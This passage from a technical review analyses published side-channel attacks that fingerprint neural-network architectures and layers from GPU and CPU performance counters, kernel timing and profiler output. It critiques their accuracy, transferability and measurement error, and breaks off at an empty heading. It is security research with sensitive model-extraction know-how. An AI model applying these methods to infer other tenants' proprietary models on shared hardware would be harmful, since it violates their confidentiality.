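The observer's kernel read a number from memory, squared it and wrote it back, so contention for either memory or arithmetic could slow it down. In the other virtual machine, one of five image networks (VGG-16, AlexNet or one of three versions of GoogLeNet) ran inference on ImageNet photographs. For each network, Liu and colleagues recorded 1,000 sequences of 1,000 durations, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They calculated over 1,200 statistical features per sequence and kept 400.

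A random forest and a nearest-neighbours classifier both identified the network with 100% accuracy. With the same features, naive Bayes reached an F1-score of 0.90, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, reached only 0.50.

In this closed-set test, the observer only had to pick one of five networks, so a perfect score doesn't mean that it recognised any layer. Liu and colleagues say that the GoogLeNets loaded the GPU much more heavily than the other two networks, which alone would narrow the choice. If they recorded each network's sequences one after another, a random split would also put sequences recorded under nearly identical conditions in both the training and test sets, the problem described earlier for CPU counters.

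The experiment shows that blocking access to counters doesn't remove contention. It also provides one of the few results for inference on a shared GPU. But the chip's memory could support only two virtual GPUs, so the observer and the victim were the only tenants.

### Counters on the links between GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs at once, and the GPUs exchange data over dedicated links. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied NVLink, NVIDIA's version of these links, on a server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google cloud machine with eight V100s. The observer and the victim ran on different GPUs connected by the same link.

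NVIDIA's profiling interface offers 14 counters for NVLink traffic. In tests, the counters labelled "user" covered only the observer's own transfers, while the "total" counters included everyone's. A "total" counter therefore lets the observer count a neighbour's traffic directly instead of inferring it from displaced data. The counters also show which way the data moved, and one setting makes them report each link separately.

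The observer could also detect the victim through delays. A transfer of only 4 bytes by another program slowed the observer's transfers by more than 10%. Ordinary users can't always read the counters, so Zhang and colleagues used these delays as their main source of information and then tested how much the counters added.

The experiments used 18 programs. Ten trained neural networks and eight simulated molecules. The networks ranged from simple ones, such as a regression model and a recurrent network, to AlexNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Each network trained for 100 iterations on handwritten digits. The table gives the highest F1-score among three classifiers for each set-up.

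| GPUs used by the victim | P100, delays only | P100, delays and counters | V100, delays only | V100, delays and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.69% | 92.22% | 96.77% | 97.78% |
| 4 | 88.04% | 95.43% | 89.17% | 88.60% |
| 8 | 82.27% | 90.91% | 73.41% | 85.40% |

Adding counters raised the best score by 7 to 10 percentage points on the P100s. On the V100s they made a large difference only when the victim used all eight GPUs. With 50 recordings per program and a fifth of them held back, the test set had 180 recordings, so one percentage point is about two recordings. The scores average over all 18 programs, so they don't show how well the classifiers separated the ten networks from one another.

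The method of training helps explain why the networks were distinguishable. Each GPU had a copy of the network and worked on part of every batch, so the GPUs had to exchange weights or weight updates in each iteration. In their standard forms, VGG16 has about 138 million weights and ResNet-18 about 12 million, so one exchange of 32-bit numbers moves roughly 550 MB for VGG16 and 47 MB for ResNet-18. An observer can tell the networks apart by the size and timing of these transfers without knowing that either network contains a convolution. If each GPU instead ran inference on its own inputs, there would be little reason to exchange data and this signal might almost disappear. Zhang and colleagues left the recovery of layer details to future work.

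Another of their experiments suggests how finely an observer could follow a victim over time. One program sent a message to another by using the link or leaving it idle. On the V100 machine, the receiver got up to 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78% errors by measuring delays, but only 1.88 kilobits per second with 7.50% errors by reading counters. Zhang and colleagues blame the profiler's overhead and describe the counters as unstable and noisy. At the slower rate, each bit takes about half a millisecond, so an observer reading counters at that pace would get at most one or two readings from a layer that lasts that long, and many layers are shorter.

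They also found that counters in one virtual machine can reveal GPU traffic in another. They split a four-GPU cloud machine into two virtual machines with two GPUs each. The victim's data moved only between its own two GPUs, but a counter on one of the observer's GPUs still showed a related pattern. A classifier using this pattern identified which of 50 animated characters the victim was rendering, with an F1-score of 88.57%. They did not repeat this test with neural networks.

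### A third tenant

A shared GPU in a data centre may serve more than two programs. The table compares the conditions in the three experiments with reported accuracy.

| Experiment | Observer's measurements | Victim's work | Tenants | How the victim's run was located | Third workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2018 | Counters for its own kernels | One training program | 2 | Recording long enough to cover a whole execution | None reported |
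| Liu and colleagues | Duration of its own kernel | Inference with five networks | 2 | Labelled recordings of each workload | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Link counters and delays | Training of ten networks, plus eight simulations | 2 | Labelled recordings of each program | None reported |

In all three papers, the researchers controlled the victim's program, and none describes how to find the start of the victim's run in a longer recording. A real observer would have to find it, perhaps by noticing when an idle GPU becomes busy, but that would not work if another tenant were already using the GPU.

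A third tenant is harder to deal with than random noise because its layers change the observer's counts in the same ways as the victim's. For example, suppose the victim and a third tenant run simultaneously on the example device from the start of this section and fully share its arithmetic and memory capacity.

| Victim's layer | Third tenant's layer | Data through the cache, bytes per cycle | Arithmetic capacity in use |
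|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | None | 0.24 | 100% |
| Convolution | Convolution | 0.24 | 100% |
| Fully connected | None | 4 | 6% |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | 4 | 6% |
| Convolution | Fully connected | 4 | 100% |
| Fully connected | Convolution | 4 | 100% |

Two convolutions running together produce the same rates as one, because each runs at half speed. They also take twice as long, so the observer could mistake them for one larger layer. The victim and the third tenant swap layers between the last two rows, but the totals are identical. The observer might work out that a convolution and a fully connected layer are running together, but these counts don't show which one belongs to the victim. Real programs won't share a device so evenly, and other counters may help, but the totals still don't record which program produced each count.

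Time slicing has a similar problem, because the observer's wait now includes the third tenant's slice as well as the victim's. If the observer waited 3 ms, the victim may have run for 1 ms and the third tenant for 2 ms, or the other way round. The data left in the cache depends mostly on which program ran last.

Averaging over many passes helps less against the third tenant's interference than against random noise. It cancels the interference only if that tenant is doing something different each time the victim reaches a given layer. If both tenants run the same training program, they could stay synchronized for hours. The observer also has to find the start of each of the victim's passes before averaging them, and the third tenant's layers make those starts harder to find.

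An observer could train a classifier on mixtures, but the number of cases grows quickly. With 20 candidate networks, there are 20 cases when the victim runs alone. If a third tenant may be idle or running any of the same 20, there are 420, and different starting times or batch sizes add more.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of background workloads, but their observer used timing instead of counters. It estimated the length of the victim's time slices to identify which of 20 image models the victim was training. Across three generations of NVIDIA GPU, the average F1-score was 94.40% without background workloads. It fell to 85.87% with a fixed number of them, and to as low as 50.16% when the number varied substantially. At the lowest score, the observer would be wrong about half the time, though guessing would score only about 5%.

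The larger drop with a varying number of workloads suggests that a classifier copes better with a steady background than a changing one. A data centre where customers start and stop jobs is more like the changing case. Kim and colleagues were also choosing among complete models during training. Labelling individual layers should be more sensitive to interference, since each layer provides far fewer readings than a whole training run.

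None of the counter experiments above measured how well an observer could identify a victim's layers, or even its architecture, while a third program was running.

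## Tests on other devices and other software

The victim's device or libraries may differ from those used to train the classifier. InferNet is the broadest test of this problem. It builds on the attack in *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023), which identified 36 PyTorch image networks. Anwar and colleagues extended the list to 90 entries, then trained classifiers on one GPU or framework and tested them on another.

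Both versions use aggregate profiles. Anwar and colleagues argue that these profiles vary less between runs than kernel traces do, because totals and averages smooth out differences in scheduling and temperature.

### What kernel names reveal

One of the most useful kernels in InferNet is *volta_sgemm_128x64_tn*. Its name gives the GPU generation that NVIDIA wrote it for (Volta), the operation (single-precision matrix multiplication), the size of the output tile that each group of threads computes, and the arrangement of the input matrices. Libraries tend to use large tiles for large matrices, because a large tile on a small matrix leaves threads idle. In the profiles described earlier, GoogLeNet used a kernel with 32×32 tiles, while RoBERTa used 128×64 and 128×128.

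Running times in an aggregate profile also give information about layer size. In the usual PyTorch version of RoBERTa, each of the 24 blocks has four large matrix multiplications, whose workloads are in the ratio 1:3:4:4. The profile shows three calls per block to the 128×64 kernel and one to the 128×128 kernel, which accounts for all four. Calls to the 128×64 kernel took between 81 and 440 microseconds, with an average 2.9 times the minimum. The average would be about 2.7 times the minimum if that kernel handled the layers of relative size 1, 3 and 4, and 3 times the minimum if it handled those of size 1, 4 and 4. The kernel therefore very likely handles one small layer and two larger ones, which conflicts with Anwar and colleagues' statement that each combination of layer type and size has its own kernel.

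Raw event counts are harder to interpret than kernel names. If a library uses Winograd's method, as it probably did for the DenseNet convolution described earlier, an observer with only the operation count could mistake the layer for a smaller direct convolution. Kernel names often include the algorithm, which removes this ambiguity. They can also identify a ReLU as an element-wise operation even when its data is already in the cache and its memory counts are very different from those of other ReLUs.

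InferNet's profiles contain call counts and times for kernels and for the program's calls to NVIDIA's software, plus system readings such as clock speed, temperature and power. They don't include hardware event counts. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that nvprof, the profiler InferNet uses, can't collect hardware counters on GPUs from the Turing generation onwards. Both of InferNet's GPUs, the Tesla T4 and the Quadro RTX 8000, are Turing models. The results therefore show directly what a profiler can leak, but are only indirect evidence about performance counters.

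### Accuracy on the same GPU and framework

For the main test, Anwar and colleagues used 56 image networks and four language models, all in PyTorch on the T4. They trained on 15 of each architecture's 20 profiles and tested on the other 5. The table gives the share of test profiles that each of four of their seven classifiers identified correctly.

| Measurements used | Random forest | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbours | Neural network |
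|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 849 | 100% | 99.7% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| GPU kernels (447) | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Calls to NVIDIA's software (375) | 100% | 99.6% | 66.4% | 84.3% |
| Presence or absence only (68) | 52.4% | 52.0% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| System readings (27) | 61.3% | 43.6% | 47.3% | 58.7% |

Knowing only which kernels and other profile entries were present was enough to identify the architecture in about half the test profiles, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The classifiers did little better on their own training data, so many architectures must produce exactly the same set of entries. VGG-16 and VGG-19, for example, might launch the same kernels a different number of times. Counts and times are needed to tell such architectures apart.

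Several classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy with only three measurements: the total and average times of *volta_sgemm_128x64_tn*, and the total time of a kernel that combines partial sums. If a classifier can distinguish 20 levels of each measurement, there are 8,000 possible combinations. It can then tell 60 architectures apart as long as each has a different combination, without identifying the layers that produced it.

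The repeated profiles were also nearly identical. For most of the classifiers, one training profile per architecture worked as well as 20. The five test profiles were therefore close copies of training profiles, and the 100% result mainly shows that a classifier can recognise a program it was trained on. The test was closed-set identification, meaning that every network tested was also in the training set. The attacker also runs the victim's program under the profiler.

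The 90 architectures include at most 67 different designs, because 23 of the 30 TensorFlow networks also appear among the 60 PyTorch entries. The reported tests cover the PyTorch entries and the 24 TensorFlow image networks, but none clearly includes the six TensorFlow language models.

Anwar and colleagues also tested modified image networks, replacing each network's 1,000-output final layer with a 10-output layer and retraining on CIFAR-10. A random forest still identified every architecture. The accuracy of a neural network classifier using all 450 kernel measurements outside memory management fell to 61.4%, but selecting the 25 most useful measurements raised it to 95.2%. Using too many measurements can therefore make a classifier sensitive to details that have little to do with the rest of a network's design.

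Another test used networks with half their weights removed, and the random forest and naive Bayes classifiers again scored 100%. However, the pruning was unstructured, which means it set individual weights to zero without changing the size of any matrix. Standard kernels still multiply by the zeros, so the profile should hardly change. Removing whole filters would have been a harder test because it changes the matrix sizes.

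### A different GPU

To test across GPUs, Anwar and colleagues trained on profiles from one device and tested on profiles from the other, using the 25 selected measurements. They report how often they identified the exact architecture and how often they identified its family, such as ResNet or VGG. The last row shows the score for always guessing the same EfficientNet, a member of the largest family, assuming equal numbers of profiles for all 56 image networks.

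| Classifier | RTX 8000 to T4, exact | RTX 8000 to T4, family | T4 to RTX 8000, exact | T4 to RTX 8000, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 71.4% | 96.7% | 74.6% | 96.3% |
| Random forest | 42.5% | 81.4% | 45.3% | 59.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.2% | 74.1% | 28.1% | 51.2% |
| Logistic regression | 34.1% | 78.5% | 28.5% | 48.1% |
| Neural network | 10.7% | 32.5% | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| Same answer every time | 1.8% | 20% | 1.8% | 20% |

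The test networks also differed from the training networks in their final layer, which had 10 outputs instead of 1,000. This difference probably explains little of the loss of accuracy, because with the same change and the same 25 measurements on a single GPU, naive Bayes still scored 100% and the neural network 95.2%.

The best result, about 75%, also depends on choosing the right classifier. An attacker with no labelled profiles from the victim's GPU would have to choose one by running tests on their own GPU. The random forest did best in those tests but identified fewer than half of the architectures on the other GPU.

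Anwar and colleagues don't explain why naive Bayes did better. It may rely more heavily on the number of calls, which stays the same on a faster GPU as long as the library picks the same kernels. The common version of naive Bayes fits a bell curve to each measurement for each architecture. If $x_i$ is measurement $i$, and $\mu_{a,i}$ and $\sigma_{a,i}$ are its average and standard deviation over the training profiles of architecture $a$, then

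$$P(a \mid x) \propto P(a)\prod_i \frac{1}{\sigma_{a,i}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x_i-\mu_{a,i})^2}{2\sigma_{a,i}^2}\right)$$

Running times vary a little between repeated runs, but call counts usually don't, so $\sigma_{a,i}$ for a call count is close to zero (the software adds a tiny amount to avoid dividing by zero). As a result, a small difference in a call count outweighs a large difference in time. A nearest-neighbours classifier, by contrast, gives both kinds of measurement similar weight once they are on the same scale. If this explanation is right, a classifier that used only call counts should transfer better than one that used only times, which would be easy to test.

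A classifier that relies on kernel times can misclassify networks on another GPU even if every kernel speeds up by the same factor. Suppose one network spends 6 ms in a matrix kernel on the T4 and another spends 10 ms. On a GPU 1.8 times as fast, the second network spends 5.6 ms in that kernel, so a classifier trained on the T4 would label it as the first.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. A naive Bayes classifier trained on the T4 and tested on the RTX 8000 reportedly ranked the true architecture first 74.6% of the time but in the top five only 74.1% of the time, which is impossible for a single set of predictions. The error is too small to affect the overall pattern, but differences of a percentage point in these tables are probably not meaningful.

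Anwar and colleagues describe aggregate profiles as "hardware-agnostic" within one GPU generation. The results support this fairly well for architecture families when the attacker uses naive Bayes, but even that classifier misidentified at least a quarter of the exact architectures. The claim is also limited to Turing GPUs. The best kernel's name includes a GPU generation, and NVIDIA's libraries for later GPUs have kernels with different generation labels. A classifier that treats each name as a separate measurement would have no value for a familiar kernel if its name changed.

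### A different framework

Anwar and colleagues compared 24 image networks in TensorFlow with their PyTorch versions. They report that the two frameworks use largely separate sets of kernels, although both rely on NVIDIA's libraries.

| Classifier | PyTorch to TensorFlow, exact | PyTorch to TensorFlow, family | TensorFlow to PyTorch, exact | TensorFlow to PyTorch, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 58.2% | 80.0% | 64.1% | 78.3% |
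| Random forest | 51.6% | 91.0% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.5% | 82.7% | 36.7% | 59.9% |
| Logistic regression | 26.1% | 67.4% | 20.8% | 41.3% |
| Neural network | 9.3% | 27.6% | 11.2% | 29.4% |

Eight of the 24 networks are EfficientNets, so always answering "EfficientNet" would get the family right 33% of the time if the test profiles had the same mix. The neural network classifier scored below 33% in both directions. The random forest's 91% accuracy is much more useful, because an attacker who knows the family has only a few networks left to consider.

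The researchers' data preparation may have made transfer harder. When a profile lacked a kernel, they filled in that kernel's average measurements across the data set and recorded the absence in a separate column. A TensorFlow network that never runs a PyTorch kernel could therefore appear to spend an average amount of time in it. A classifier that doesn't use the separate column treats this value as a real measurement.

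Training on profiles from both frameworks restored the accuracy. The random forest and naive Bayes classifiers reached 100%, nearest neighbours 96.5% and the neural network 84.4%. Anwar and colleagues conclude that mixed data can remove the dependence on a framework. However, the training data then includes the victim's framework, so the result does not test transfer to an unseen one. An attacker would need new profiles for every framework, and perhaps for every version that uses different kernels. The tests used one version each of PyTorch and TensorFlow.

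Needing training profiles from the victim's type of GPU and framework may not be a serious obstacle for an attacker who has the right equipment. A profile takes 45 to 120 seconds to collect, and one per architecture is often enough. An attacker who doesn't know which GPU or framework the victim uses has to measure more combinations. Anwar and colleagues report no test with training profiles from both GPUs.

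### Families on small devices

In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices* (2022), Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues tried to identify only a network's family, using readings available to an ordinary user. They ran PyTorch image networks on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as cameras and robots. About every 1.6 ms, a system tool reported total memory use and the load on the GPU and each CPU core. These readings are summaries of how busy the whole device is, not counts of hardware events.

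The Jetson's CPU and GPU share the same memory, so total memory use rises as a program loads a network and its weights and starts to process an image. Patwari and colleagues took the middle eight seconds of each recording and rescaled the readings from 0 to 1, which kept the shape of the memory curve but removed its absolute size. A classifier based on decision trees then sorted the recordings into eight families.

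The classifier was 99% accurate on 640 test recordings of networks included in its training data. With memory-use data alone, it was 98.3% accurate. Accuracy dropped considerably with less than three seconds of data. A single inference normally takes much less than three seconds, so the classifier probably relied heavily on how each program loaded, and the readings provide little information about individual layers.

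Patwari and colleagues also tested on networks absent from the training data. For example, they trained on VGG-11 and VGG-19 and tested on VGG-13 and VGG-16. Across five families, accuracy was 87.2% with all the readings and 89.8% with only memory and CPU load. These are good results, but the new networks all belonged to families in the training data, and several were between two training networks in depth.

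The attack was more sensitive to other changes. When the networks had a 10-output final layer and processed small CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the known networks fell to 71.7%, and the classifier got every AlexNet recording wrong. An encryption program running in the background reduced accuracy to 86.4% when it worked on 10 MB of data, 42.6% with 50 MB and 16.9% with 100 MB. The last figure is close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight families, although the program used only a small fraction of the Jetson Nano's 4 GB of memory.

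Patwari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more powerful Jetson models, training a new classifier for each device, and call the attack portable. Their results show that the method works on several devices, but not that a classifier trained on one device works on another.

| Device | Known networks | New networks from known families |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 99% | 87.2% |
| Jetson Xavier NX | 98.5% | 79.8% |
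| Jetson TX2 | 98.9% | 95.6% |

The TensorFlow test also appears to have used a new classifier. It scored 99.1% on known networks and 94.0% on supposedly new ones, but the networks came from only four families, and DenseNet-201 is listed in both the training set and the test set of new networks.

Knowing a network's architecture family may help an attacker create adversarial inputs. Patwari and colleagues attacked a DenseNet-121 that was about 83% accurate on ordinary images. Adversarial images made using three DenseNets reduced its accuracy to 28%, while those made using ResNets, MobileNets or VGGs reduced it to between 51% and 61%. But one of the three DenseNets was also a DenseNet-121, so some of the advantage may have come from knowing the exact architecture.

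### Why the same network gives different profiles

Libraries choose kernels to suit the hardware, so the same layer can run different code on another GPU. When Wang and colleagues compared operations from language models across nine NVIDIA GPUs, the serving program, vLLM, sometimes selected a different kernel or divided the work into a different number of thread groups, even on partitions of a single GPU. The researchers excluded those cases to compare identical code, but an attacker can't exclude such cases from a victim's network.

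A change of framework has a similar effect. *Hermes Attack* (2020), which recovers networks from the traffic between a CPU and a GPU, notes that a new framework changes how each layer works and which kernels it uses. The attacker can work out how layers correspond to kernels by running known layers in the new framework, but this again means collecting new training data.

Even identical kernels don't speed up evenly. Wang and colleagues describe an attention kernel that divided its work into 128 tiles on an H20 GPU with 78 SMs. Fifty SMs processed two tiles each while the other 28 processed one. If each SM handles one tile at a time, the number of rounds on a GPU with $S$ SMs is

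$$\text{rounds} = \left\lceil \frac{128}{S} \right\rceil$$

One version of the H100 has 114 SMs, 46% more than the H20, but would still need two rounds, while another version has 132 and would need only one. A classifier therefore can't correct its times with a single factor based on the number of SMs.

Wang and colleagues tested Habitat, an existing method that predicts a kernel's running time on one GPU by scaling its measured time on another by the ratio between their hardware. It was off by an average of 9.4% between two GPUs of the Ada generation and 47.4% from the H20 to the 114-SM H100, both from the Hopper generation. Their own method, which models the delays in each part of the GPU, was off by 7.5% to 12.9% across five pairs of GPUs. Errors of that size could still cause architectures with similar running times to be mistaken for each other.

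Event counts can also change when the code stays the same. Wang and colleagues ran a kernel for SiLU, an activation function, on all 114 SMs of an H100 and then on 16. Delays from queueing for memory fell from 11.8 to 3.8 cycles per instruction because fewer SMs were competing for it. Fixed delays inside the processor barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.7. A classifier that uses total stalled cycles would therefore receive very different values for the same activation layer on the same chip.

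Cache size affects the memory counts. The GPUs Wang and colleagues tested have second-level caches ranging from 24 MB in the DGX Spark to 128 MB in the RTX PRO 6000, even though both are from the Blackwell generation. For a batch of 50 images, the ReLU in the earlier worked example reads a 40 MB array that the previous layer has just written. The 128 MB cache may still hold the whole array, but the 24 MB cache can't, so the DGX Spark's GPU has to fetch much of it back from main memory.

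### Counters that change between generations

The hardware events that a classifier relies on also change. An older NVIDIA profiler guide lists metrics separately for three groups of GPUs, and the company's later manual, *Nsight Compute Command Line Interface*, includes tables that translate old metric and event names into new ones. Before using old training data, an attacker would have to translate every measurement and check that the new one counts the same thing.

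Some measurements have no working replacement on a given GPU. In a forum post, *Question about nvprof metrics*, a Tesla T4 user reported that the suggested substitutes for an old floating-point count returned "n/a". This one report doesn't establish the cause, but a classifier that needed the count would have lacked that input.

The way a tool combines counts can also change. On Volta and earlier GPUs, according to Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA's tools could report a separate value for each hardware unit, such as each SM. The tools for Turing and later GPUs give only a sum, average, maximum or minimum over all units of the same type, although the hardware still counts events in each one. Suppose a kernel executes 1 million instructions. The sum is the same on every GPU, but the average is 25,000 per SM on a T4, which has 40 SMs, and about 13,900 on an RTX 8000, which has 72. A classifier trained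 on averages would therefore receive different inputs for the same work.

Wang and colleagues built a separate catalogue of available events for each chip they studied. The one for the H100 lists 2,785 basic counters and about 236,000 metrics calculated from them.

These changes affect most of the GPU experiments described earlier. The K40, GTX 745, P100 and V100 all predate Turing, so a classifier trained on their counters would at least need its measurements translated before it could run on a current GPU. Li and colleagues did use newer GPUs, but they trained separate predictors for each one. None of these experiments tested a layer-type classifier on a different GPU generation from the one it was trained on.

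## Studies of error in the counters

Counter readings can differ between two runs of the same program on the same machine. To see how researchers deal with this, Das and colleagues reviewed 56 papers from fields such as performance analysis, debugging and power modelling, and 41 security papers that relied on counters. In a group of fields that included performance analysis and high-performance computing, more than 45% of the papers advised against using counters, mainly because the values weren't repeatable or the events differed between processors. All 41 security papers recommended counters, but only four acknowledged that counts vary between identical runs, and none of the 41 tried to correct the error.

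*Tintin* (Li, Sudvarg and colleagues, 2025) traces counter errors to the processor, the operating system and the method of measurement. For example, a program may occupy different memory addresses in each run or share the processor with different background tasks.

### Overcounting and interrupts

Das and colleagues tested the counters by running 21 small programs with known numbers of instructions 100 times each on three generations of Intel processor. The counters recorded at least one extra instruction and one extra branch for every program. Most of the excess matched the number of page faults, which occur when a program first uses a 4 KB page of memory and the operating system has to supply it. For one loop that should have executed 1,543 instructions and caused 512 page faults, the counter read 2,055, exactly the sum of the two.

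This error is small for a neural network layer. The ReLU in the earlier worked example writes 802,816 bytes, or 196 pages, so a new output array would add about 196 counts. The layer executes a load, a comparison and a store for every 16 numbers, or about 37,600 instructions in total, so the error is about 0.5%. It would be far smaller for the convolution.

Instructions that repeat themselves cause a much larger discrepancy. One test program stored a byte a million times with a single repeating instruction, and the counter recorded 253 instructions, because the processor counts all the repetitions as one instruction. Many memory-copying routines use such instructions. A concatenation layer, which mainly copies arrays, could therefore move a lot of data while barely raising the instruction count.

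Interrupts, which pause a program so that the operating system can respond to a timer or a device, also add to the counts. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) explains that each return from a hardware interrupt adds a branch to the interrupted program's count. Only a few timer interrupts occur during a layer that lasts a few milliseconds, so they have little effect on its branch count.

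Sometimes the count is correct but the event isn't quite what its name suggests. In *CounterPoint*, Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared two Intel events related to looking up memory addresses. The first should never have exceeded the second under the usual understanding of the hardware, but it did. They attribute this to undocumented behaviour, such as lookups that the processor abandons partway. A classifier can still learn from an event like this, but an observer who uses a formula to convert counts into layer sizes is more likely to get them wrong.

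### Counts from the wrong process

Das and colleagues also measured how much faulty counts affect a classifier meant to identify malware families. Each sample contained four consecutive recordings of five events, taken every 512,000 instructions. One method, common in security research, checked which program was running only when it made a recording. If the operating system had switched to the malware 100,000 instructions earlier, the other 412,000 instructions were counted as the malware's even though a different program had run them. The second method also saved and restored the counters at every context switch. Web videos and other programs kept the processor more than 60% busy during both tests.

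| Test, F1-score | Check at recordings only | Save and restore at every switch |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless, average of three classifiers | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 15 classes, decision tree | 0.746 | 0.823 |
| 15 classes, nearest neighbours | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Delf family only, decision tree | 0.621 | 0.941 |
| Poshkill family only, decision tree | 0.351 | 0.345 |

Results on the two-class test barely changed, while those on the finer distinctions improved by 7 or 8 percentage points on average and by 32 for one family. Layer classification also has several classes, some of them very similar, so it may be closer to the finer distinctions.

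To explain the difference, Das and colleagues point to a Poshkill program that had 11,735 context switches in a minute. Each switch could spoil two recordings, and they estimate that this would affect about 15% of the program's samples. But in the table, Poshkill's score didn't improve with clean counts. The classifier kept confusing it with two other families that attach themselves to files similarly. Attributing counts correctly likewise won't help a classifier separate two layer types if their recorded events are nearly the same.

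Linux avoids this error when an observer asks for one process's counts, but those counts can still include work unrelated to the layers. Li, Sudvarg and colleagues note that many tools start counting when a process begins, so their counts include its start-up.

### Multiplexing

Counter multiplexing can produce much larger errors, because the software multiplies each partial count by the ratio of time enabled to time counting.

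If a convolution causes 1,000 cache misses per millisecond for 5 ms, and a pooling layer then causes 200 per millisecond for 5 ms, the true total is 6,000. If the software counts misses only during the convolution, it counts 5,000 and the estimate is 5,000 × 10/5 = 10,000. If it counts only during pooling, it counts 1,000 and the estimate is 2,000.

Shorter turns reduce the error. Li, Sudvarg and colleagues give 4 ms as the default in Linux. With turns of that length, software that counts misses from 0 to 4 ms and again from 8 to 10 ms records 4,400 in 6 ms and estimates 7,333 for the full 10 ms. With turns of 0.5 ms, it would spend equal time on each layer and estimate the correct total of 6,000, but it would have to change events eight times as often.

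The gaps between an event's turns on the counter are a bigger problem for an observer who wants a reading from every layer. If a gap lasts 4 ms, eight consecutive layers of 0.5 ms each could run before the counter records that event again.

Banerjee and Kalbarczyk (2021), in *BayesPerf*, report an average error of 58% when 35 events took turns on an Intel processor, compared with counting four at a time. They had no exact count to compare with, so they aligned separate runs in time, and the 58% includes some ordinary variation between runs. Li, Sudvarg and colleagues ran a Go-playing program ten times on a processor with four general-purpose counters. The number of last-level cache misses was stable when they recorded up to four events and varied widely with eight or 16. In *CounterPoint*, the noise from 19 events made it impossible to tell, with 99% confidence, whether one count was larger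 than another.

An observer can avoid multiplexing by recording fewer events. Kumar and colleagues used four events, which would need only three programmable counters on the Intel processors that Das and colleagues describe, because completed instructions have their own counter. The observer can also run the program several times, recording different events each time, but *Measuring Software Performance on Linux* (2018) points out that this works only if the workload is repeatable.

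Statistical methods can recover some of the lost accuracy. *BayesPerf* uses known relationships between events. For example, memory traffic depends on the number of last-level cache misses and the size of a cache line, so each count helps to check the other. This reduced the average error from 40.1% to 7.6%. *Tintin* divides counter time among the events to minimise the expected error, and its estimates were about three times as accurate as those of the best earlier method. It also improved a detector for a rootkit (malware that hides inside the operating system). Neither paper reports a test on neural network layers.

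### Layers shorter than a sample

Even without multiplexing, readings at fixed intervals can hide layers shorter than the interval. Suppose an observer takes 1 ms samples, and a layer that lasts 0.2 ms causes 3,000 misses per millisecond while its neighbours cause 1,000. The sample that contains the short layer records 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 3,000 = 1,400 misses. A 0.4 ms layer with 2,000 misses per millisecond would produce the same count, as would a single layer that ran throughout the sample at 1,400. The observer can't distinguish these cases from the count alone.

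If samples last $T$ and a layer lasts $D$, the layer is certain to fill at least one whole sample only when $D \geq 2T$. When $D$ is between $T$ and $2T$, whether the layer fills a sample depends on where the sample boundaries fall, and a layer shorter than $T$ always shares its samples with its neighbours. To guarantee a sample that contains only the 0.2 ms layer, the observer would need to read the counters at least every 0.1 ms, or 10,000 times a second.

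Researchers often sample much less frequently. *SPEC CPU2026 Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of standard processor benchmarks, sampled every 10 ms to follow changes within each program. On the 3 GHz example processor from earlier, the 3×3 convolution takes 2.4 ms and its ReLU takes 0.13 ms, so a 10 ms sample would combine about four such pairs.

Sampling faster disturbs the program more. In *When Sampling Lies*, Devsot, Yang and colleagues (2026) profiled a Huawei phone with a version of the usual Linux tool. When they asked for ten times as many samples, they got only about seven times as many, because the tool limits how much processor time it uses. In another test, they interrupted a program 4,000 times a second while it read an array at random, and first-level cache misses rose by a factor of 15 to 46. The array was already in the cache, so the normal number of misses was presumably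 very low, and a layer that streams its data from memory would show a much smaller relative increase. But for a layer whose data fits in that cache, the observer's interrupts could cause most of the misses.

GPU profilers can avoid mixing neighbouring layers by recording one value per kernel. Wang and colleagues explain that profilers can also sample at fixed intervals, which shows changes within a long kernel but mixes neighbouring layers when kernels are short.

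### Clock speed and the profiler

Processors change their clock frequency to save power or avoid overheating, which slows some layer types more than others. At 3 GHz, the example convolution takes 2.4 ms and the fully connected layer takes 5.6 ms. If the processor slows to 1.5 GHz while memory keeps its speed, the convolution takes 4.8 ms because arithmetic limits it, but the fully connected layer still takes 5.6 ms. The fully connected layer then takes 1.2 times as long as the convolution, down from 2.3 times. The ratio between their cycle counts falls by the same amount, so counting cycles instead of time doesn't solve the problem.

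*Rigel* (2026), a study of Apple's M4 Max GPU, found that short kernels ran at either a low or a high clock speed, while long ones stayed at the high speed. A short layer could therefore have two typical durations.

Profilers sometimes fix the GPU's clock speed to make measurements repeatable, but this can create a different error. According to *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026), NVIDIA's Nsight Compute fixes the GPU at its base clock by default, which distorts kernel times. With this setting off, its times closely matched those of Nsight Systems, another NVIDIA profiler. Neither profiler's times can be checked against a run without a profiler, because such a run doesn't provide individual kernel times.

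Nsight Compute also relies on replay, as *KEET* (2026) describes, and each pass can change what is in the cache. If a profiler clears the cache before every pass, a ReLU has to fetch its input from memory, although in normal use the previous layer may have left it in the cache. *Reconstructing Fine-grained Memory Reuse Structure in GPU Kernels* (2026) compared replayed counts with its own record of every memory instruction and treats their agreement as support for both methods, since replay has small errors of its own.

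Adding measurement code to a kernel avoids replay but slows the kernel down. *KPerfIR* (2025), a tool that works this way, has an overhead of 8.2% and a relative error of 2%. It corrects its timings afterwards by subtracting the time needed to read the clock.

### Random error and bias

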